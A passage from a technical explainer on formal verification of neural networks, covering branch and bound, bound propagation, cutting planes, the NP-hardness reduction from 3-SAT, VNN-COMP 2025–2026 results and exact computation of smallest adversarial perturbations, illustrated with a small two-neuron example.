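| inactive | relaxed | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Since (1, 0) attains y = 2, these leaves also show that the maximum is exactly 2. Finding it took three cases rather than four because the first leaf did not need to fix h2. In a large network, closing a case early can avoid very many deeper cases.

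Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu. Halving every coordinate once creates 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. Splitting on neurons avoids this dependence on the number of inputs, although there can be many unstable neurons too. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Verifiers use heuristics to choose which input or neuron to split next, and a poor choice can waste the effort, as the cut at x1 = 0 did.

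### Carrying splits into the bounds

Splitting on a neuron's sign makes the neuron affine and restricts the inputs to those that produce that sign. Plain backward propagation uses only the first effect, because it still takes the final maximum or minimum over the whole input set.

The loss shows up when a verifier tries to prove that y is never negative. On the leaf where both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. But both neurons are active only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, which implies x1 ≥ 0, so the true minimum on this leaf is 0.

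A linear program can include the two restrictions as extra inequalities. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes them without a solver by adding multipliers. For any β1 ≥ 0 and β2 ≥ 0, every input on the leaf satisfies

2·x1 ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2),

because the subtracted terms are not negative there. The right-hand side is a linear function, which the verifier can minimise over the whole square by the usual formula. With both multipliers at 0 the bound is −2, with both at ½ it is −1, and with both at 1 everything cancels and the bound is 0. For a neuron split to be inactive, the sign of the extra term is reversed. As with the slopes α, every permitted choice gives a valid bound, and gradient steps find good ones.

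The restrictions matter for completeness as well as speed. Suppose X is only the strip with x1 between −1 and −0.5. Each neuron is still unstable on it, but no input makes both active. Plain propagation computes a lower bound of −2 for the "both active" leaf, and the verifier is stuck because there is no neuron left to split. *Fast and Complete* therefore adds a feasibility check, and calls a linear programming solver only when that check needs one. The multipliers can also show that the leaf is empty. If both equal β, with β above 1, the lower bound on the strip is β − 1, which grows without limit as β increases. This could not happen if even one input satisfied both restrictions.

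Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. *Fast and Complete* reports a speedup of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still describes linear bound propagation with branch and bound as the state of the art for verifying a network on its own.

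### Cutting planes and multi-neuron relaxations

Tighter relaxations are an alternative to more splitting. The triangle is the best convex description of one ReLU when only the range of its input z is known, but it does not account for which values of x produced that z. At (1, −1), for example, z1 and the true value of h1 are both 0, but the triangle allows any h1 up to 1. Anderson and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that the error can become arbitrarily large as the number or range of inputs grows.

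A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For the first neuron, one such inequality is

h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

It holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. At (1, −1) it forces h1 to be 0. The corresponding inequality for the second neuron is h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splitting. Anderson and colleagues derive the complete family of such inequalities for a ReLU whose inputs fill a box. The family is too large to list for a neuron with many inputs, but finding one that a given relaxed solution violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Adding a few rounds of these inequalities reduced a commercial solver's solution time by orders of magnitude on some verification problems with digit classifiers.

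Each of those cuts concerns one neuron. A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons jointly. On the small network, the joint inequality

h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2

is valid on the whole square. Its right-hand side equals 1 + x1, so it too proves y ≤ 2, whereas the sum of the two separate triangles gives only 2 + x1. The improvement comes from excluding combinations in which both neurons are near the tops of their triangles.

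Computing joint inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for a small subset and use ordinary single-neuron bounds elsewhere. They choose the subset with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting probably has a relaxation that is too loose. Added to the verifier Marabou, the method solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected digit classifiers and reduced running time by 17%. These gains are relative to Marabou's earlier bounds, so they don't show how the method compares with other verifiers.

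α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, combines bound propagation, neuron splits and two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and then recomputes the limits. On the small network, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 shows that y can reach 2.5 only where x1 is at least 0.5. After clipping the square to that strip, z1 and z2 lie in [−0.5, 2], the triangles shrink, and

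y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + 0.5) + 0.8·(z2 + 0.5) = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves "y stays below 2.5" without any splits. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers say that clipping more than halved both problem size and running time on one family of hard problems, in which the network's output is used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

### Why the worst case is exponential

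None of these improvements rules out exponential growth. Splitting on all n unstable neurons can create 2ⁿ cases, and there is strong reason to think that no algorithm avoids such growth on all networks. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that every counterexample must have a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and that the problem must be at least as hard as every other problem with such certificates. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which none is known.

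The second part depends on translating logical formulas into networks. A formula in the standard form is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "p or not q or r". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with up to three alternatives per clause is satisfiable, is NP-complete.

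The SAT ReLU benchmark in the VNN-COMP 2025 report carries out the translation for 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the formulas behind the construction:

- **Variables.** Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The expression "not p" has the value 1 − p.
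- **Clauses.** Each clause becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its alternatives). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- **First output.** y1 is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause neuron outputs 0.
- **Second output.** y2 adds up p − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables. Each term equals the smaller of p and 1 − p, so y2 is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

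A counterexample is an input that gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. One exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it encodes a satisfying assignment. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs only one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, so it is quick to build.

For the four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q", the neurons compute ReLU(1 − p − q), ReLU(q − p), ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(p + q − 1), respectively. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and y1 is 0 at all four corners of the input square. But at p = q = 0.5, all four neurons output 0 and y1 is 1. Only the second output, which is 1 there, rules this input out.

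The triangle relaxation no longer forces p to be 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(2p − 1) receives values between −1 and 1, so its upper line is exactly p, and the relaxed network can output y2 = 0 for any p. It therefore cannot exclude the input (0.5, 0.5). Splitting on the neuron restores the constraint, because the term is p in the inactive case, so p must be 0, and 1 − p in the active case, so p must be 1. Each split amounts to guessing whether a variable is true or false. The benchmark's largest formulas have 100 variables and therefore about 10³⁰ possible assignments, although a good search can discard most of them in large groups.

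The original proof contained errors in both parts. To force inputs close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a small ε. As Manino and colleagues point out, every x between 0 and 1 satisfies this. The four-clause formula above would then count as satisfiable, because of the input (0.5, 0.5). Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in the other part as well. Katz and colleagues had proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate but had not shown that its coordinates can be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, the network is affine and a linear program can find a matching counterexample in polynomial time. They repaired both parts, so the theorem stands.

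They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, the number of patterns is bounded and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

Computing smallest adversarial perturbations and reachable sets is also hard. In the SAT ReLU networks, the input set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. Every satisfying assignment is a corner of that ball, so the robustness radius from its centre is ½ if the formula is satisfiable and larger if it is not. For reachable sets, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a related network whose output is always 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and takes every value from 0 to 1 if it is satisfiable. Even estimating the network's largest output to within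 0.4 would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

These results concern the hardest networks, and trained networks are often easier to verify. In their ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

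## Deciding whether a counterexample exists

When X and Y are fixed, a verifier must return a verdict and, if it is "violated", an input that proves it. VNN-COMP tests tools on this task, so there is more evidence comparing tools on it than on finding smallest adversarial perturbations or reachable sets.

### One query from start to finish

A verifier begins by negating the rule. For the small network on the square, "y stays below 1.5" becomes a search for an input with y ≥ 1.5. Negating a classifier's rule gives several alternatives. When the correct label is 7, an input is a counterexample if any of the other nine digits scores at least as high. To prove that the rule holds, the verifier has to rule out all nine alternatives.

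For other rules, a counterexample must meet several conditions at once. Katz and colleagues checked that the ACAS Xu networks, which give the best advisory the lowest score, never rate "clear of conflict" as best when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In a counterexample, "clear of conflict" must score no higher than each of the other four advisories. The verifier can rule out a case by showing that one of these four comparisons fails throughout it.

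Verifiers usually try an attack next, because it is fast and finding a counterexample ends the run. If the attack starts at (0.5, 0.25), both neurons are active and y = 2·x1, so the gradient points towards larger x1. Following it to the edge of the square gives y = 2, which breaks the 1.5 limit. If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0.25), both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so the attack can't move. The gradient is zero on a quarter of the square, which is one reason to use many starting points. If the rule is instead "y stays below 2.5", the attack fails from every starting point, and the verifier has to look for a proof.

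It bounds y over the whole square. Backward propagation gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which is too high to prove either rule, but the input where the bound is highest is a good place to look for a violation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reads this input directly from the signs of the coefficients. Its formula gives (1, −1), where the network's true output is y = 2. For the 1.5 limit, this is a real counterexample, so the run would end here even if the attack had failed. For the 2.5 limit, it is a spurious counterexample, an input that breaks the rule in the relaxation but not in the network.

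The verifier then uses branch and bound, which needs three cases to prove the 2.5 limit. In general, the verifier returns "violated" as soon as it finds a real counterexample in one of the cases, and "holds" when no open cases remain.

This sequence varies between tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, then computes increasingly precise approximations of the reachable sets, and uses exact sets last. Agate, a new tool, runs its attack and its proof search in parallel.

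### What fixing X and Y saves

Only the sign of the margin matters, so a verifier can stop working on a case as soon as its upper bound on the output falls below the limit. If the limit is 2.5, a bound of 2.45 is enough, even if the true maximum is much lower, whereas a search for the largest output would have to continue.

A fixed rule also determines which quantity to bound. Suppose one class scores y and another scores y + 0.1. The second class always wins, but separate bounds on the two scores, [0, 3] and [0.1, 3.1], overlap, so they don't prove this. Backward propagation that starts from the difference between the scores gives 0.1, because y cancels. A verifier can tune its slopes and multipliers and choose its splits for this one inequality, whereas a set of outputs meant for checking any later rule has to be tight in every direction.

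*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) skips some of the bounding, since only the sign of the margin matters. As a verifier adds splits along one branch, the lower bound on the margin usually rises until it becomes positive. A conventional search computes a bound after every split. The paper's tool, BMiner, adds several splits at once, in growing steps, until the bound is positive. It then uses binary search to find the earliest point where this happens, because a proof there covers every case below it. A second version estimates how quickly the bound is rising and jumps to the point where the bound should reach zero.

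On 500 problems with handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), BMiner reduced average running time by 17% to 30%. It relies on the bound usually not falling after a split. The bound can fall because α-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split, and these can be worse than the old ones. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five networks and found that the bound never fell along 72% to 99% of the paths, depending on the network. A temporary fall can slow BMiner down, but it cannot cause a false proof, since every closed case still has a valid bound.

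### Four ways to search

Reluplex treats a neuron's input z and output h as two separate variables. It first ignores the requirement that h = ReLU(z) and uses the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. It then repairs the neurons whose values disagree, one at a time. A search for y ≥ 1.5 on the small network could run as follows:

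| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the linear constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 should be 0 |
| Change z1 to match h1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 should be 0.5 |
| Change h2 to match z2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The last row describes a real run of the network, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, and the search never had to split. However, repairing one neuron can break another. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repeated repairs to it have failed, which is called lazy case splitting. For y ≥ 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. Splitting eventually produces cases such as "both active", where y = 2·x1, and the simplex method shows that no x1 up to 1 gives y ≥ 2.5. Li and colleagues describe Reluplex as the first scalable verifier of its type and the foundation for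 Marabou.

NSVerify gives the entire problem to a mixed-integer solver, with the negated rule as one more constraint. There is nothing to minimise or maximise, so the solver can stop at the first solution, which is a counterexample. NSVerify's bounds are loose because it uses a large constant in place of each neuron's own limits. Some current tools use a mixed-integer solver as a fallback. Bright, which entered the competition in 2026, passes individual cases to one under certain conditions.

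α,β-CROWN may need more cases than a method that solves a linear program for each one, but it can process thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers usually run on the central processor, so calling one for each case would hold up the graphics processor. By 2025 the best tools in the competition were converging on the same combination of linear bound propagation and branch and bound, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

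NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. It represents each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and uses bounds and linear programs to detect impossible combinations of states. When it finds one, it records the reason as a clause that all later cases must satisfy. For example, in the strip of the square with x1 between −1 and −0.5, no input makes both neurons of the small network active, so the clause is "h1 is inactive or h2 is inactive". After that, choosing "h1 active" forces "h2 inactive" without further bounding.

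The clause can avoid more repeated work in a larger network. Suppose those two neurons were part of one, and the verifier had already split on ten others before it found the contradiction. An ordinary search could rediscover the contradiction under each of the 1,024 combinations of those ten neurons' states, while the clause rules it out under all of them. This works only if the clause lists just the few splits that cause the contradiction, because a clause that lists every split on the current branch excludes only that branch. BICCOS, one of the cutting-plane methods in α,β-CROWN, similarly derives new inequalities from cases the search has already closed.

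### Using spurious counterexamples to choose splits

Verifiers have usually chosen which neuron to split using general measures, such as the width of its range or its estimated average effect on the bound. A spurious counterexample is more specific because it shows where the relaxation is inaccurate.

For the rule "y stays below 2.5", the relaxation allows y = 3 at the spurious counterexample (1, −1), while the true output is 2. The first neuron's upper line gives h1 = 1 there, although the true value is 0. The second neuron's upper line gives the correct value, h2 = 2. The verifier should therefore split on the first neuron, since it causes the whole error. When h1 is active, the new bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is highest at (1, 1). Only the second neuron has an error at that point, so the verifier splits on it next and completes the proof with three leaves.

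Li and colleagues turn this into a score for each unstable neuron:

score = |A| × (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

A is the neuron's coefficient in the bound on the margin, and z* is the neuron's input at the spurious counterexample. The score is zero if the bound uses the neuron's lower line, because α-CROWN can adjust that line's slope without splitting, whereas l and u fix the upper line.

The neuron with the widest input range is not always the best one to split. In one of their examples, neuron A has inputs between −2 and 18, neuron B has inputs between −4 and 4, and both have equal weight. At the spurious counterexample, A receives 8 and B receives 0. The linear upper bound on the neuron's output is too high by 1 for A and by 2 for B, so splitting B removes twice as much error there, even though its range is narrower.

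They built the rule into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates the benefit of each split, and FSB, which tries out candidate splits before choosing. The entries are the mean number of branches and the mean time:

| Networks | BaBSR | New rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
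| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

The new rule's mean time was lower than BaBSR's on two of the four sets and lower than FSB's on only one. On the Wide network, the new rule was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems, but a few very large searches raised its mean. The experiments support ignoring lower lines more strongly. Among problems that both versions solved on the Base network, including lower lines raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855.

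### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks are a useful measure of progress because researchers have verified the same properties since 2017. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query, which keeps the whole set within six hours.

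In July 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck each settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the 45 networks to check the threshold property that Reluplex had proved for 41 of them.

Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. All three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor, but nnenum settled 183 queries without using one. Splitting is essential even for these small networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, settled only 92 queries.

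Now that the original queries have been solved, two new sets of queries use the same family of networks to test properties that could not be written before VNN-LIB 2.0. One set tests monotonicity, which means that an output moves consistently in one direction as an input changes. The other tests whether two networks agree. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties. The 50 agreement queries were harder. α,β-CROWN settled all of them, 46 with proofs, while PyRAT settled 40 and Vibecheck 38.

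### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

The competition organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between a machine with more processor cores and one with a graphics processor. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and a correct verdict within that limit earns the same points regardless of how long it takes. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track.

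In 2025 there were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, and seven tools completed the evaluation. The subjects included collision avoidance, image classification, malware detection, aircraft maintenance and controllers for physical systems. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries, six extended benchmarks and 13 tools. The counts below, which Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report, are for the regular track:

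| Tool | 2025: violated | 2025: proved | 2025: total | 2026: violated | 2026: proved | 2026: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 2,575 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 2,092 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 2,437 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 1,101 | 963 | 1,028 | 1,991 |
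| CORA | 946 | 926 | 1,872 | 898 | 878 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

The benchmarks changed between the two years, so a higher total does not by itself mean that a tool improved. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular queries. Five sets of image classifiers accounted for 190 of the 209 queries it did not settle.

Vibecheck took second place. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines techniques from several earlier families of verifiers, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound search, which runs on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT uses the same settings on every benchmark, which its developers present as an advantage for ordinary users.

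SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the more sophisticated α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. One benchmark, safeNLP, raises the first figure considerably because it supplies nearly a third of all queries and many easy violations. Without safeNLP, the figures are 66% and 24%. Splitting and tighter bounds therefore help mostly with proving properties, though a basic attack also misses many violations.

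### Realistic changes to an input

Many of these properties concern norm balls, and critics object that real inputs rarely vary within such small, uniform limits on each pixel. When a camera moves or an object turns, almost every pixel can change by a large amount while the content stays the same. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the new image would also contain images full of noise. The classifier would fail on some of those, and the verifier would report a violation unrelated to the movement.

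One reply is to put a generator in front of the classifier. The generator g is a network that turns a short list of numbers v, such as an angle and a few lighting settings, into an image. The property becomes

if v is in V, then f(g(v)) is in Y.

Since g followed by f is a network, a verifier that supports the layers of both can check it without new theory. The verifier also has far fewer inputs to split. A counterexample is a particular v, and the user can pass it through g to see the image that causes the failure.

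The developers of Marabou contributed a benchmark of this kind in which a generator applies a shearing distortion to handwritten digits. V is a ball of distortion settings around the average setting for each image. In 2026 six tools settled all 72 queries, proving the property in 64 and finding counterexamples in eight. Another benchmark joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the property is that the estimate stays close to the intended distance. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries. A third benchmark connects a generator of runway images to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Nine tools settled all 60 of its queries.

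A proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces a vehicle half hidden by snow, the proof does not cover one. The generator can also produce images that no camera would take, and a counterexample among them is weak evidence that the real system would fail. Users therefore need evidence from outside the verifier that the generator represents the relevant conditions.

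MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, projects a detailed three-dimensional scan from slightly different camera positions, rather than using a learned generator, and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The resulting box contains every image in the projected range, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. Three tools settled 99 of 100 queries, but the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, so these results do not show that a classifier tolerates ordinary camera motion.

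Text poses a similar difficulty because a sentence has no obvious ball around it. For safeNLP, the designers altered each sentence by changing characters and words and by paraphrasing it with a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converted all the versions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the input set is the smallest box that contains them. The property holds if a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The benchmark uses two datasets, one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other about medical queries.

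α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries, but this does not amount to verifying a language model. The network under verification has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, while Sentence-BERT lies outside the proof. A new paraphrase may have an embedding outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Conversely, some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 violations are not necessarily 662 sentences that the classifier gets wrong.

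### Which networks current tools can decide

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The following results are for α,β-CROWN in 2026:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
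| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its queries. In some of these queries, only one pixel can vary, which leaves most neurons stable. The drone controller has 275 parameters, but its queries cover whole regions of possible states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled more than nine of its 80 queries.

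The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. Relusplitter, a benchmark-creation tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable but its outputs stay the same. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries, NeuralSAT settled 108, and PyRAT settled 94.

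Whether a verifier can settle a query also depends on how the network was trained. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained so that a verifier could certify their robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 queries, although on one network it ran out of time on 14%. This training reduces accuracy. Two of the networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, correctly classify only about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

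Transformers are harder to verify partly because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that sum to one. Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear in each case. The attention operations are curved, so splitting their input range only produces shorter curves, which still have to be approximated. Each split improves the approximation without making it exact, so a search that ends on every ReLU network may not end on a transformer.

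The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard type of layer with an easier one. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property allows each colour value to change by at most one step out of 255. Among the leading tools, Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN, settling 111 of the 200 queries.

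Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, although it settled only 49 of the 200 queries on the CIFAR-100 networks. The benchmark's designers removed inputs on which a strong attack succeeded, so they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, which can report false proofs.

The percentages for the transformers and the residual networks come from queries deliberately chosen to be difficult. The designers also removed queries that basic bound propagation could settle, and the time limit was 100 seconds per query. Tools would settle a larger share of an unfiltered set.

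Networks with binary weights remain difficult to verify. On a set of such traffic sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 queries, but no tool proved any property.

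## Computing the smallest harmful perturbation exactly

A verifier that only has to decide whether a property holds can stop at the first counterexample. Finding the robustness radius takes further search, because a counterexample can only lower the upper bound on the radius. The verifier must continue until it has ruled out any counterexample closer than the nearest one found.

Suppose a search around the origin for violations of "y stays below 1.5" first finds (1, 0). This proves that the property fails on the square, but the radius could still be anything up to 1. If the search then finds (0.8, 0.3), where y = 1.6, the upper limit on the radius falls to 0.8. Even after it finds (0.75, 0), which is at the smallest possible distance, it still has to prove that no closer input violates the property.

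### The program for the small network

The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU also works for this problem, with the distance as the quantity to minimise. On the square, each hidden neuron receives values between −2 and 2, so the full program is:

minimise ε, subject to
−ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε,
h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − δ1), h1 ≤ 2·δ1,
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2·(1 − δ2), h2 ≤ 2·δ2,
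h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5,

with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and δ1 and δ2 equal to 0 or 1. Each setting of δ1 and δ2 fixes an activation pattern and leaves an ordinary linear program.

| h1 | h2 | Condition for y ≥ 1.5 | Nearest such input | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2·x1 ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, 0), among others | 0.75 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 |
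| inactive | inactive | 0 ≥ 1.5 | none | infeasible |

The radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.75.

A solver can skip some patterns because relaxed versions of the program give lower bounds on the distance. With neither neuron fixed, the relaxation lets y be as large as x1 + 2, so the origin seems to break the rule and the bound is 0. Fixing h1 as active raises the bound to 0.25, and fixing it as inactive raises it to 0.5.

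A violation the solver has already found can help it close the remaining cases. After finding the violation at (0.75, 0), the solver only needs to search the box of radius 0.75, where the neurons' limits shrink from ±2 to ±1.5. These limits raise the bound for "h1 inactive" from 0.5 to 0.75, so that case cannot contain a closer violation and the solver can close it without splitting on h2. The bound for "h1 active" rises only to 0.375, so the solver still has to split that case.

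### Tightening the limits first

Loose bounds on neurons' inputs slow a mixed-integer search, so MIPVerify tightens them before the search begins. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) call this progressive bounds tightening in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The tool first bounds each neuron's input with interval arithmetic. If the bounds show that the neuron is always active or always inactive, it leaves them as they are, since tighter bounds would not simplify the program further. It solves linear programs, which give tighter bounds, only for neurons whose input could still be positive or negative. It similarly bounds the output scores and drops any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

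Tjeng and colleagues tested these ideas on a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs, using yes-or-no queries at a fixed radius. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, compared with 7.8 seconds without the interval step. It took 58 seconds when the limits had to hold for every possible image, not just those in the norm ball. Replacing the separate limits l and u with one symmetric limit raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

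The 58-second result is relevant to minimisation because a search for the radius has no ball fixed in advance. The user can set one by searching only within a chosen distance of the reference input, but if that ball contains no violation, the user learns only that the radius is larger than the chosen distance.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their method finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbations for small digit classifiers two to three orders of magnitude faster on average than Reluplex. They took Reluplex's times from another group's paper, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

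MIPVerify was also the first method to determine exactly how often an MNIST classifier fails when every pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, it found a misclassified image within that distance for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Earlier methods had only shown that the figure lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. Checking the full test set took about 10 hours on eight processor cores. The result shows whether each image's robustness radius exceeds 0.1, but not the exact radius.

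The lower figure, 4.11%, came from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. The attack missed more as the radius grew. The four classifiers below share one architecture, and each was trained for the radius at which the researchers tested it:

| Radius | Images PGD broke | Images that can be broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
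| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

Exact distances show for which images PGD misses an adversarial example that exists. With one random starting point per image, PGD was very successful when the nearest misclassified image was close to the original, and much less so when that distance approached the radius under test. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just inside the tested radius, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

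MIPVerify's running time depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons. A second classifier, also with 4,804 ReLUs but trained differently, took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5, and had an average of 546 unstable neurons instead of 121. MIPVerify could handle a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs because fewer than 2,000 of them were unstable on average. It reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

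### Bisection

Bisection halves a bracket around the radius with each call to a yes-or-no verifier. For the small network, start with the bracket [0, 1], since (1, 0) breaks the rule:

| Call | Radius tested | Verdict | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | holds | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | 0.75 | violated | [0.5, 0.75] |
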